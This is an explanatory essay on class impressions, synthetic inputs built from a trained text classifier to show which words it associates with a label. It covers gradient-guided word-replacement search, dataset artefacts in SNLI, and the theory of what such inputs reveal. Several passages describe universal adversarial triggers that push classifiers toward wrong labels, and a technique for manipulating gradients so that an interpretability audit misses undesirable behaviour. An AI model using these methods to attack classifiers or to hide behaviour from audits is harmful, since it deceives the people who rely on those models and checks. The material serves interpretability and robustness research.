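# Class impressions: synthetic inputs as evidence of what a text classifier has learned

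## Text classifiers, misleading cues and the idea of a class impression

A class impression is an input that a researcher constructs using only a trained classifier. The researcher searches for the words, or the pixels in image models, that make the model most confident in one chosen label. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) ran such a search on a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, without using any film reviews. One result for "positive" began "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". Although this doesn't read like a real review, it gives some idea of which words the model associates with praise.

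Interest in such strings comes from an old worry that classifiers can be right for bad reasons. A model may associate the word "sleeping" with a label only because the people who wrote its training data often used that word in examples with that label. If class impressions exposed such habits, anyone with the model could look for them without the data. It is still unsettled whether class impressions do expose them, and most of the direct evidence comes from one paper by Singla and colleagues, on models that are small by today's standards.

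### From words to a label

A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns one label from a fixed set. One of the simplest kinds is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate in *Speech and Language Processing* with a short film review. They describe the review by six numbers, including how many of its words are on a list of positive words (three) and how many are on a list of negative words (two). Each number has a weight, which the model would normally learn from labelled reviews. In this example, the positive count has a weight of 2.5 and the negative count has a weight of −5.0. The model multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the results and a constant, which gives 0.833 for this review.

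That sum is the logit. It can be any real number, so the model passes it through the sigmoid function to get a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and σ(0.833) ≈ 0.70

The review is therefore positive with probability 0.70, according to the model. Where there are more than two labels, each label c has its own logit z_c, and the softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities that add up to one:

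p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

"Class score" can refer to either a label's logit or its probability. A label's probability can rise even when its logit stays the same, if the logits of the other labels fall.

In a neural classifier, nobody picks the six numbers by hand. *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers* (Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov, 2018) describes a typical design. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. A bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the sequence forwards and backwards, combines each vector with its context. A pooling step then keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the sentence, and a last layer computes the logits. Later models such as BERT use different layers between the embeddings and the logits.

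The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the score would rise if that number increased very slightly and the others stayed fixed. In logistic regression, the slopes of the logit are the weights. If we ignore the small change in length, one more positive word in Jurafsky and Martin's review adds 2.5 to the logit and raises the probability from 0.70 to about 0.97. One more negative word lowers the probability to below 0.02.

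In a neural network, the gradients are taken with respect to the coordinates of the embeddings, and they depend on the rest of the sentence, so "good" can have one gradient after "very" and another after "not". A gradient is reliable only for small changes, but changing a word means replacing it with another, whose embedding may be far away. Gradients still carry useful information about words. Sachan and colleagues observed that the keywords most typical of a label have larger embedding gradients during training than other words do.

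### Three tasks

Singla and colleagues computed impressions for three tasks, each with a standard dataset.

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text is favourable. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. One of its examples is "Roger Dodger is one of the most compelling variations on this theme", which is positive. Changing "most" to "least" makes it negative, though "compelling" is still there. Socher and colleagues tested models on 21 positive sentences and their negations. A model that counts words and word pairs detected the reversal in 19% of cases, and their own network, which combines words along the grammatical structure of the sentence, did so in 71%. So even in sentiment analysis, where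 single words carry much of the meaning, a list of the words that most influence a model doesn't show how it handles them in combination.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which contains 570,152 sentence pairs. In a typical pair, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport", and the label is entailment.

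Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005) describes the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which holds 5,801 pairs of sentences from news stories. Human judges accepted 67% of the pairs as equivalent. In one accepted pair, both sentences report that the euro has passed $1.18, its highest since January 1999, but one uses "price" and the other "level". Dolan and Brockett kept only pairs with at least three words in common, so the corpus has no pairs without shared words and doesn't determine how a classifier trained on it should label one.

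Sentiment differs from the other two tasks in a way that matters for class impressions, because a word like "captivating" is good evidence of a positive review wherever it appears. In contrast, a hypothesis is a contradiction only in relation to a particular premise, so a model that can pick the label from the hypothesis alone is using something other than the relation between the sentences.

### Labels that leak from the hypothesis

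Models can do this surprisingly well. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied sources, the same approach reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for guessing.

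In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the test on ten datasets. Their model scored 69.0% on SNLI and, on six of the ten datasets, beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

The explanation lies largely in how Bowman and colleagues collected the data. They showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 people contributed, and many of them seem to have used the same shortcuts. For the true caption, the shortcut was to make the original vaguer, so that a dog became an "animal" and a guitar an "instrument". For the possibly true caption, it was to add a detail or a purpose, which brought in words like "tall" and "because". For the false caption,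 it was to say that the people in the photo were "sleeping", which rules out nearly any other activity, or to use a negation such as "nobody" or "no". "Cat" also marks contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues give an example on their conference poster, in which three dogs race on a track in the premise and three cats do so in the hypothesis.

The instructions may have strengthened these cues. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were later among the words most typical of entailment.

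Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artefacts. They are one source of spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data without determining the right answer to the task. Some cues are properties of the whole sentence rather than particular words. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, so length alone is a clue. In another of the datasets Poliak and colleagues examined, bad grammar was a sign of the label "not entailed". A class impression is a string of words whose length the researcher usually fixes in advance, so it is unlikely to reveal a cue like sentence length.

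*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models, so replacing human writers with models does not remove the problem. The old cues are also still present in SNLI, where *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top features for contradiction in its hypothesis-only model.

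The presence of a cue in the data does not prove that an ordinary model, which also sees the premise, depends on it. To test this indirectly, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into an Easy part, which fastText had classified correctly without the premise, and a Hard part, which it had classified incorrectly. ESIM, a strong NLI model of the time that receives both sentences, scored 92.6% on Easy and 71.3% on Hard. We would expect a gap of that size if ESIM relied on the same cues as fastText, though the Easy examples could also be easier for other reasons. fastText scores zero on Hard by construction, so ESIM's 71.3% must come from something fastText lacks, most plausibly the premise. ESIM therefore probably uses both the cues and the premise.

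### Measuring how strongly a word goes with a label

To rank the give-away words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This is the same as the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label), which is easier to work with. In Poliak and colleagues' counts, "sleeping" occurs 108 times in SNLI hypotheses, and 88% of those are labeled contradiction. Contradictions make up about a third of the data, so the ratio is 0.88 / 0.33, or about 2.6, and the base-2 PMI is 1.4. The PMI is zero when a label is as common with the word as it is in the data overall, and negative when it is less common.

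Raw PMI has a weakness for rare words. "Opposing" occurs five times in the same counts, always with entailment, and so gets the highest PMI that three equally common labels allow. Five occurrences could easily be luck. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by smoothing, which here means adding 100 to every count before computing anything. Applied to Poliak and colleagues' figures, purely as an illustration, the correction changes the order completely:

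| Word | Occurrences | Main label | Share with that label | Raw PMI | PMI with 100 added to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 108 | contradiction | 88% | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| Nobody | 52 | contradiction | 100% | 1.58 | 0.37 |
| opposing | 5 | entailment | 100% | 1.58 | 0.05 |

So whether a word has "high PMI" depends partly on the smoothing. PMI is also a property of the dataset, and one can compute it without training a model.

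### Asking the model instead of the data

Constructing a class impression requires the model but not the data. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu introduced the term in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) for synthetic images that an image classifier assigns to a category with high confidence. They chose the name because they saw these images as impressions that the training data had left in the model's parameters. Singla and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2021.

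Both groups wanted to attack classifiers, not explain them, and needed a substitute for training data they did not have. In the text case, the aim was to find universal triggers, short word sequences that push a model towards one label when added to almost any input. After seeing the sentiment results, Singla and colleagues also suggested that class impressions "can be used to interpret what a model has learnt". This suggestion needs its own evidence, because an input can be useful for building an attack and still be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary sentences.

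Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, distinguish local explanations, which deal with a single prediction, from global ones, which describe the whole model. They place class explanations, which summarise the model with regard to one label, between the two. Class impressions are class explanations, though "global" is precise enough when contrasting them with local explanations.

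Madsen and colleagues use the SST sentence "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" as an example. The correct label is negative, but the model in their example gives that label a probability of only 0.18. A local explanation is meant to identify which of the five words led to the mistake, and "handsome" is an obvious candidate. A class impression for "positive" is meant to show which words the model associates with that label in general. "Handsome" might not appear in it, because other words could raise the score more. An impression full of "captivating" and "enthrall" would also not explain why the model got this sentence wrong.

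Suppose someone runs the search on an NLI model and "sleeping" appears in the impression for contradiction. The model may not use that word when it classifies real pairs of sentences. The search can produce strings very unlike anything a person would write, and a word that scores well in a meaningless string may have little effect in a normal one.

Even if the model does use the word, it is hard to say whether the cue is spurious. Someone who is sleeping is not playing football, and "animal" does follow from "dog". Gururangan and colleagues point out that artefacts make the collection as a whole lopsided without making any single example wrong. Poliak and colleagues found a harder case in a dataset where a model could tell, without any premise, that "experts were sentient" is true and "the campaign was sentient" is false, which looks more like knowledge of the world than reliance on a spurious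 cue.

A reader who already knows that "sleeping" is a misleading cue in SNLI will recognise the word at once in a class impression. But the people with most to gain from class impressions have only the model, and they would have to pick out the misleading cue from a string of odd words without knowing what to look for.

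## How a class impression is computed for text

Singla and colleagues compute a class impression by starting from a meaningless sequence of words and improving it word by word, using gradients to choose which replacements to try. Trying every sequence would be infeasible, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^43 sequences of ten words.

This search is adapted from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which used it to find universal triggers. A trigger has to work on many existing inputs, so Wallace and colleagues attach it to a batch of real examples and average the gradients over the batch. Computing a class impression involves no batch, because the sequence being built is the whole input.

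### The objective

Let x be a sequence of words, c the chosen label and L(c, x) the loss, a number that is small when the model gives c a high probability. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, L(c, x) = −log p_c(x). The class impression is then

x* = argmin_x L(c, x)

or, equivalently, the sequence with the highest p_c.

The first two equations in the paper by Singla and colleagues conflict. The first defines the class impression as the sequence that maximises L, while the second, which selects the replacement words, minimises an estimate of L. If L is the loss, the first equation describes the text that the model is least likely to label c, so it makes sense only if L there means the model's confidence. Minimising the loss in both equations removes the conflict.

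### The search, step by step

1. Start with a sequence such as "the the the the the" and look up the embedding e_i of each word.
2. Run the model forwards to get the loss for c, then backwards to get the gradient of the loss at each embedding.
3. At each position, estimate how much the loss would change if another word, with embedding e′, took that place. The estimate is (e′ − e_i) · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient at that position.
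4. Take the k words with the lowest estimates, put each of them into the sequence in turn, and run the real model to get the true loss.
5. Keep the best one or few sequences (the "beam") and go on to the next position. After the last position, return to step 2, and stop when the loss no longer falls.

The estimate in step 3 comes from *HotFlip* by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), who changed single characters to try to fool classifiers. In one of their examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" moves a news story about Soweto's 100th birthday from "World" (57%) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). They chose the change with the largest estimate to raise the loss of the correct label. The search for a class impression is meant to lower the loss of a chosen label, so it uses the change with the smallest estimate.

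Ebrahimi and colleagues write the estimate differently. They represent each symbol as a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 that marks the symbol, and subtract the derivative for the old symbol from the derivative for the new one. For words, the result is the same. An embedding is a one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so the derivative for a word is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient. Since e_i is the same for every candidate at a given position, it affects the ranking only in comparisons between replacements at different positions.

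The estimate saves a lot of computation. With ten positions and 20,000 words, testing every replacement exactly would take about 200,000 runs of the model. The estimates need one forward run, one backward run and many dot products, and Wallace and colleagues note that the dot products for one position take less computation than a forward run in all the models they studied. Checking 20 candidates at each position then adds 200 runs. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same estimate to choose the word changes in one model's written reasoning that would most harm a second model trained on it.

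Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates per position in step 4 greatly improved their triggers. A wider beam gave little or no improvement for classifiers, though it helped a lot in reading comprehension. They used 20 candidates for sentiment and 40 for SNLI, with a beam size of one for both. We expect these results to hold for class impressions too, because the search is nearly the same.

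### One replacement worked out

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the chosen label is "positive", and the search is for a word to replace one "the". The embedding of "the" is (0, 0) and the gradient of the loss there is (−2, 1), so increasing the first coordinate lowers the loss and increasing the second raises it.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| enthrall | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.5 × (−2) + (−0.5) × 1 = −3.5 |
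| dull | (−1, 1) | (−1) × (−2) + 1 × 1 = 3 |
| film | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.3 |

"Enthrall" has the lowest estimate, so it is selected. But the loss can't actually fall by 3.5. If the model initially gave "positive" a probability of 0.5, the loss was 0.69, and it can fall by at most that much because cross-entropy is never negative. The estimates are therefore useful for ranking candidates but not for predicting the loss.

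### When the estimate misleads

The ranking can be wrong too, because the gradient is reliable only close to "the", and "enthrall" is some distance away. A linear estimate also favours distant words. A word at (3, −1), twice as far out as "enthrall" in the same direction, would get −7 regardless of its actual effect on the model.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, had this problem when searching for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary items that make a language model behave erratically. They considered only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token and ran the real model on the best eight. This makes the estimates more accurate but the steps shorter. The nearest neighbours of "the" are probably other function words, so a search for a class impression that starts there might need many steps to reach "enthrall", or might never reach it.

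Another source of error is that each estimate assumes the other words stay the same. For example, suppose the text is "not good" and the chosen label is "positive". Replacing "not" with "very" or "good" with "bad" makes the phrase more positive, but making both changes gives "very bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues deal with this by recomputing the gradient after each change. The search for class impressions also partly avoids the problem, because step 4 tests candidates for the second position with the first replacement already in place.

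How well the ranking works seems to depend on the model. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied prompts that maximise internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a language model much larger than the classifiers in the work on class impressions. They found that a token's rank by gradient barely predicted whether swapping it in would help. If that is also true of class scores in large models, the improvement comes mostly from testing candidates in step 4, and the gradient does little more than supply them. The ranking may work better on the classifiers in the earlier work, but Wallace and colleagues benefited from extra candidates, which suggests that the top-ranked word often isn't the best one there either.

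Someone can also make the gradients misleading on purpose. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes merging a classifier with a second network built to dominate the merged model's gradients. The merged model makes similar predictions to the original, but its gradients point to the first token or to very common words, and HotFlip becomes much less effective. So if a model's supplier has something to hide, an unremarkable class impression is weak evidence that the model has no undesirable behavior. Testing candidates on the real model doesn't help if the misleading gradients keep the important words from becoming candidates.

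### Logit or probability

The loss depends on the probability of the label, but one could maximise the label's logit instead, and the two can lead to different words. The gradient of the log-probability is

∇ log p_c = (1 − p_c) ∇z_c − Σ_{k≠c} p_k ∇z_k

The first term raises the logit of the chosen label, and the second lowers the logits of the others. Consider an NLI model that starts with equal logits, and three imaginary replacements in a search for "contradiction":

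| Replacement | Entailment logit | Neutral logit | Contradiction logit | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.79 |
| B | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0.91 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |

B scores highest if the target is the probability of contradiction, although it leaves the contradiction logit unchanged. If the target is the logit, the highest score goes to C, even though it makes contradiction no more likely than before.

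Image researchers have mostly preferred logits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose them because of cases like B, and reported that maximising the probability gave less striking images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also found that logits gave better images, but suggests that the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. The paper reports that a standard remedy for that difficulty brought no improvement, so the reason is still unclear.

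Both groups judged how the images looked, which doesn't help much in choosing a target for text. The label a classifier returns depends only on the differences between its logits, and C doesn't change those. The probability seems the better target for finding out what makes a model predict contradiction rather than another label. However, some words in the impression may be there only because they count against entailment or neutral, as B does.

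Probabilities also saturate. Once the first few words have raised p_c to 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. The remaining words together can lower it by at most that much, so they may be in the impression for almost no reason.

### Length and starting words

Singla and colleagues varied the length and the starting words, which gives many impressions for each label instead of one. A longer sequence can change the model's output more. In the trigger experiments of Wallace and colleagues, one added word reduced a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. In a class impression, though, a longer sequence can also contain more words that have little effect, because of the saturation.

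The evidence is mixed on whether the starting words matter. Wallace and colleagues also tried starting from the token closest to the average of all the embeddings, and from several random sequences. The final losses were similar, and they concluded that there are multiple effective triggers. But Cardoso and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, the starting prompt strongly affected whether the search found a highly activating prompt.

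A single impression is an incomplete list of the words the classifier associates with a class. If different starts lead to different words with similar losses, a word missing from one impression may appear in another. If they lead to different losses, some of the searches got stuck at worse solutions. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from images, in which one optimised picture suggested that a unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising several pictures at once, with a penalty for similarity, showed that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Running the search from many starts is a simple way to get some of the same variety in text.

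### Sub-word tokens and contextual embeddings

BERT and similar models split rarer words into pieces, and the search replaces pieces, not whole words. The result may contain fragments that don't form a word. It may also split into different pieces once it is written out as text. If the search puts "un" next to "able", the tokeniser may convert the written text to the single token "unable", which has its own embedding and possibly a different effect. Wallace and colleagues handled this by writing out the sequence after each replacement and splitting it again, and found that the problem rarely affected sequences of three to six pieces. Wu and colleagues exclude in advance any token that changes when decoded and re-encoded. Anyone who reports a class impression for such a model should at least check the score of the written text.

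ELMo, an earlier model, uses contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the words around it, so there is no fixed table of candidates to compare in step 3. Wallace and colleagues therefore searched over characters, which do have fixed embeddings. One trigger they found, "u^{b", lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. It works as an attack but doesn't show which words the model relies on.

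BERT is easier in this respect, because context enters only after the input vectors are formed. Each input vector is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding (first or second sentence). Replacing a token leaves the other two parts unchanged, so they cancel in e′ − e_i, and the search can use the table of token embeddings as usual.

### Two sentences at once

For natural language inference (NLI), Wallace and colleagues inserted their trigger words into the hypotheses of real examples, which already had premises. Singla and colleagues work without data, so they search for the premise and the hypothesis together.

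This makes the result harder to interpret. If the impression for contradiction has "awake" in the premise and "sleeping" in the hypothesis, the score could be high because the model has correctly learned that the two words conflict, or because it associates "sleeping" with contradiction whatever the premise, which is the spurious cue from SNLI. The search can't distinguish between these explanations. One could replace the premise with neutral words and run the model again. If the score stayed high, that would suggest the model relies on the cue, at least for text this strange.

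### Why gradient ascent on embeddings fails

A simpler method works for images. Simonyan and colleagues start from a blank image and repeatedly change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the class score, with a penalty on large pixel values. Every intermediate result is an image, so they can stop at any point and look at it.

The same procedure also raises the score when applied to embeddings, but the vectors it produces needn't belong to any word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried it on Imaginet, a network trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of Imaginet predicts the next word of a caption and the other half predicts visual features of the scene. They optimised the embeddings freely, then looked up the nearest real word for each one. The average cosine similarity to that word was only 0.24, where 1 means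 the same direction and 0 means unrelated. These words activated their targets less than text from a simple corpus search did.

This problem doesn't show up in the two-coordinate example, because following the gradient from (0, 0) leads almost straight towards "enthrall". Imaginet's embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, so far more directions have no word nearby.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, found an even larger gap in BERT. They optimised inputs for 924 single neurons and got an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word for each neuron. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to their nearest words, which is below the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". In 99.7% of cases, converting the vector to its nearest word did not give the word that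 activated the neuron most.

A compromise is to take a small step along the gradient, move to the nearest real word, and repeat. Wallace and colleagues found that this converged more slowly than the first-order estimate.

### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Poerner and colleagues had more success with a method that uses mixtures of words and gradually makes them less mixed. At each position t, the method keeps a probability distribution p_t over the vocabulary and feeds the model the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by p_t. The probabilities can change smoothly, so gradient ascent works on them. Without the gradual unmixing, however, gradient ascent may settle on an even blend of many words, which is again unlike anything the model saw in training.

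To prevent that, they add random noise and a "temperature" τ:

q_t = softmax[(log p_t + g_t) / τ], with g_{t,v} = −log(−log u_{t,v})

Each u_{t,v} is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for every word v. The model receives the blend given by q_t instead of p_t. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so picking the word with the largest value in q_t is the same as drawing a word at random according to p_t, which means less likely words are sometimes tried.

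Lowering τ concentrates the blend on the most probable word. Without the noise, three words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those weights at τ = 1. The weights become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5, and the first word gets more than 0.99 at τ = 0.1. Poerner and colleagues lower τ slowly during the search, so the search begins with smooth mixtures and ends close to single words. They then take the most probable word at each position.

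The Gumbel-softmax sequences activated their targets more strongly than the best five-word sequences from a large corpus of similar text. This held in both halves of Imaginet, at the output and in the hidden layer (p < 0.001 in all four comparisons). Some of the targets are very similar to class scores, such as the logit for "umbrella" as the next word. For that logit, the best text in the corpus, "a woman sitting under an", scored 13.28, and the optimised sequence, "campbell lawn raincoat under an", scored 17.54.

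For another output, "race", the best corpus text was about a horse at a finish line, while the optimised sequence had words for both horses and motorcycles. People rarely put the two in one caption, so a corpus search was unlikely to show that the output responds to both. But the optimised sequence for a food-related unit began with "fangs", which is hard to interpret. Poerner and colleagues assume that a higher activation means a better representation. Their comparison shows that the method optimises activation well, but it doesn't test whether the extra words reflect how the model treats normal captions.

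Baeumel and colleagues object to the method because it only allows real words. They argue that an explanation made of words misses most of what a neuron encodes, because words activate single neurons in BERT about 3% as much as free vectors, which need not match any word. This seems a weak objection for class impressions. A text classifier in use only receives embeddings from its table, so its response to a vector between words does not affect its mistakes. Baeumel and colleagues also accept that their free vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit a quirk of the network without representing anything it has learned.

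### What each approach needs

None of these searches requires the result to be readable. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsensical phrases to updating each token separately, and describes later work that generates the words jointly with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce text. Such a generator makes the text more natural but adds patterns of its own. *Feature Visualization* describes the same problem with learned priors for images, where it may be unclear what came from the model under study and what from the prior.

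The approaches also differ in how much access to the model they need. Computing gradients requires the weights, so a researcher who can only send the model text and read its scores must use a method that works without gradients.

| Approach | Weights and gradients | Real text | Text generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every replacement exactly | no | no | no |
| First-order replacement, as in class impressions | yes | no | no |
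| Universal trigger search | yes | yes (about 3,000 examples per class for SNLI) | no |
| Gradient ascent on embeddings | yes | no | no |
| Gumbel-softmax relaxation | yes | no | no |
| Corpus search | no, if the target is a class score | yes | no |
| Generator-based search | depends on the method | only to train the generator | yes |

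## What maximising a class score can show in theory

Even if the search finds the text with the highest possible class score, how much that text reveals depends on how the model combines words. The simplest case is a linear bag-of-words model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights regardless of word order.

### The impression of a linear model

For a text of n words, such a model scores "positive" against "negative" as

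z(x) = b + w(x_1) + w(x_2) + … + w(x_n)

where w(v) is the weight of word v and b is a constant. No term involves two positions at once, so we can maximise each position separately, and the best choice is always the word with the highest weight. The class impression is therefore that one word, repeated n times. It reveals a single entry in the model's table of weights, and a longer impression reveals nothing more.

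Small changes to the model give a more varied list. Some classifiers record only whether a word occurs, not how often. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) says this often works better for sentiment. In such a classifier, repeating the top word adds nothing to the class score, so the impression contains the n highest-weighted words once each.

If the target is a probability, a third label can also keep the best input from being one repeated word. Suppose all three logits of an NLI model start at zero, each copy of word A lowers the entailment logit by 3, and each copy of word B lowers the neutral logit by 3. Two copies of A give contradiction a probability of 0.50, because the neutral logit is still zero. One copy of each word gives 0.91.

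The neural sentiment model that Singla and colleagues studied is not linear. Still, one of its ten-word impressions contains "energizes" three times, which is roughly what we would expect if the model partly adds up the effects of words.

### Naive Bayes and PMI

Most classifiers get their weights from a long optimisation. In naive Bayes the weights come directly from word counts, so we can trace an impression back to the data. The model assumes that, once the label is known, the words of a text are independent of each other. Bayes' rule then gives

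log [p(+|x) / p(−|x)] = log [p(+) / p(−)] + Σ_i log [p(x_i|+) / p(x_i|−)]

This is a linear model, in which the weight of a word is

w(v) = log [p(v|+) / p(v|−)]

Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, call this quantity the log-count ratio. It has a simple relation to PMI. Since PMI(v, +) = log [p(v|+) / p(v)], and likewise for the negative label, subtracting one from the other removes p(v):

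PMI(v, +) − PMI(v, −) = log [p(v|+) / p(v|−)] = w(v)

So the impression of a naive Bayes model consists of the word with the largest gap between its two PMIs. Anyone with the training data could find the same word by counting. A neural network is not guaranteed to behave this way, so Singla and colleagues measured the PMI of their impression words.

### Extreme words and common words

Suppose "enthrall" occurs 9 times in positive reviews and never in negative ones, while "good" occurs 900 times in positive reviews and 300 times in negative ones. Both classes contain the same total number of words, so the totals cancel and only each word's two counts matter. Without smoothing, "enthrall" would have an infinite weight because its negative count is zero. The table gives the weights, in natural logarithms, after adding 1 or 10 to every count.

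| Word | Positive count | Negative count | Weight, adding 1 | Weight, adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enthrall | 9 | 0 | log(10/1) = 2.30 | log(19/10) = 0.64 |
| good | 900 | 300 | log(901/301) = 1.10 | log(910/310) = 1.08 |

If these were the two strongest words, a five-word impression would be "enthrall" five times in the first case and "good" five times in the second. The order flips when the added number passes about 4.6, even though the reviews are the same. A neural network has no such number, but penalties on large weights and stopping training early probably limit the influence of rare words in a similar way. Two networks with nearly equal accuracy might therefore have quite different impressions.

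Even with the lighter smoothing, "good" matters far more to the model's predictions overall. Its 1,200 occurrences add a total of about 1,300 to the scores of the training reviews, while the nine occurrences of "enthrall" add about 21. The impression contains only "enthrall" because the search maximises a word's effect per occurrence and ignores how often the word occurs. This makes the impression much more useful to someone worried about rare words with drastic effects than to someone who wants to know what drives most predictions. The latter could multiply each weight by the word's frequency, but would need some real text to estimate the frequencies.

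### Confident but not typical

It is tempting to read an impression for "positive" as the model's idea of a typical positive review. Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake:

p(x|c) ∝ p(c|x) p(x)

The left side is the probability of text x among texts with label c. On the right, p(c|x) is the classifier's confidence, and p(x) is how likely the text is to occur at all. A search that maximises only p(c|x) leaves out p(x). As *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) notes for images, this amounts to assuming that all inputs are equally likely.

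In the example with lighter smoothing and equally common labels, "enthrall" repeated five times gets a probability of 0.99999 of being positive. An ordinary sentence whose only informative word is "good" gets 0.75. Suppose the ordinary sentence is a billion times more likely to occur, which is surely an underestimate. Then the ordinary sentence is about 750 million times more likely among positive texts. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the repeated word's higher confidence can't make up the difference.

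Adding a prior, here a model of p(x), brings the result closer to real text. But even the most probable text in a class can be odd. Naive Bayes models p(x|c) directly, and its most probable five-word positive review is the most common word in positive reviews repeated five times, perhaps "the the the the the". Getting typical examples requires drawing samples rather than taking the maximum.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, built an image generator on this principle. Each step makes the image more natural, moves it towards the chosen class, and adds random noise for variety. They compared it with an earlier method that used a generator to keep images realistic but still searched for a maximum. The earlier method's results show that a prior can make an impression realistic without making it representative. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced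 close-ups of a single plant on a green background. These resembled the nine training photos that most activated the cardoon output, but randomly chosen cardoon photos were much more varied.

Without any prior, maximising a class score can produce unrecognisable inputs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed this for image networks of the time. They mutated images at random and kept the ones that raised a network's confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits gave the resulting images 99.99% confidence, though people could see no digits in them. On AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photos, one type of evolved image reached a median confidence of 88%, similar to the network's confidence on natural images.

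The images contained some features of their classes. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune explain that a classifier only has to separate the classes from each other, so the region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the region real baseballs occupy. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence slightly, much as it would in the linear model.

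They also ran the images evolved on one AlexNet through a second one that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network gave the same top label about 64% of the time. The other images seem to have depended on chance details of the first network's training. If this carries over to text, it would be sensible to train several models where possible and trust mainly the impression words they share.

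Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found a similar problem in text by deleting words from real examples. At each step they removed the word that seemed least important, as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". A model of the time predicted contradiction with confidence 0.98, and it still predicted contradiction, with confidence 0.71, when they cut the hypothesis to "dancing".

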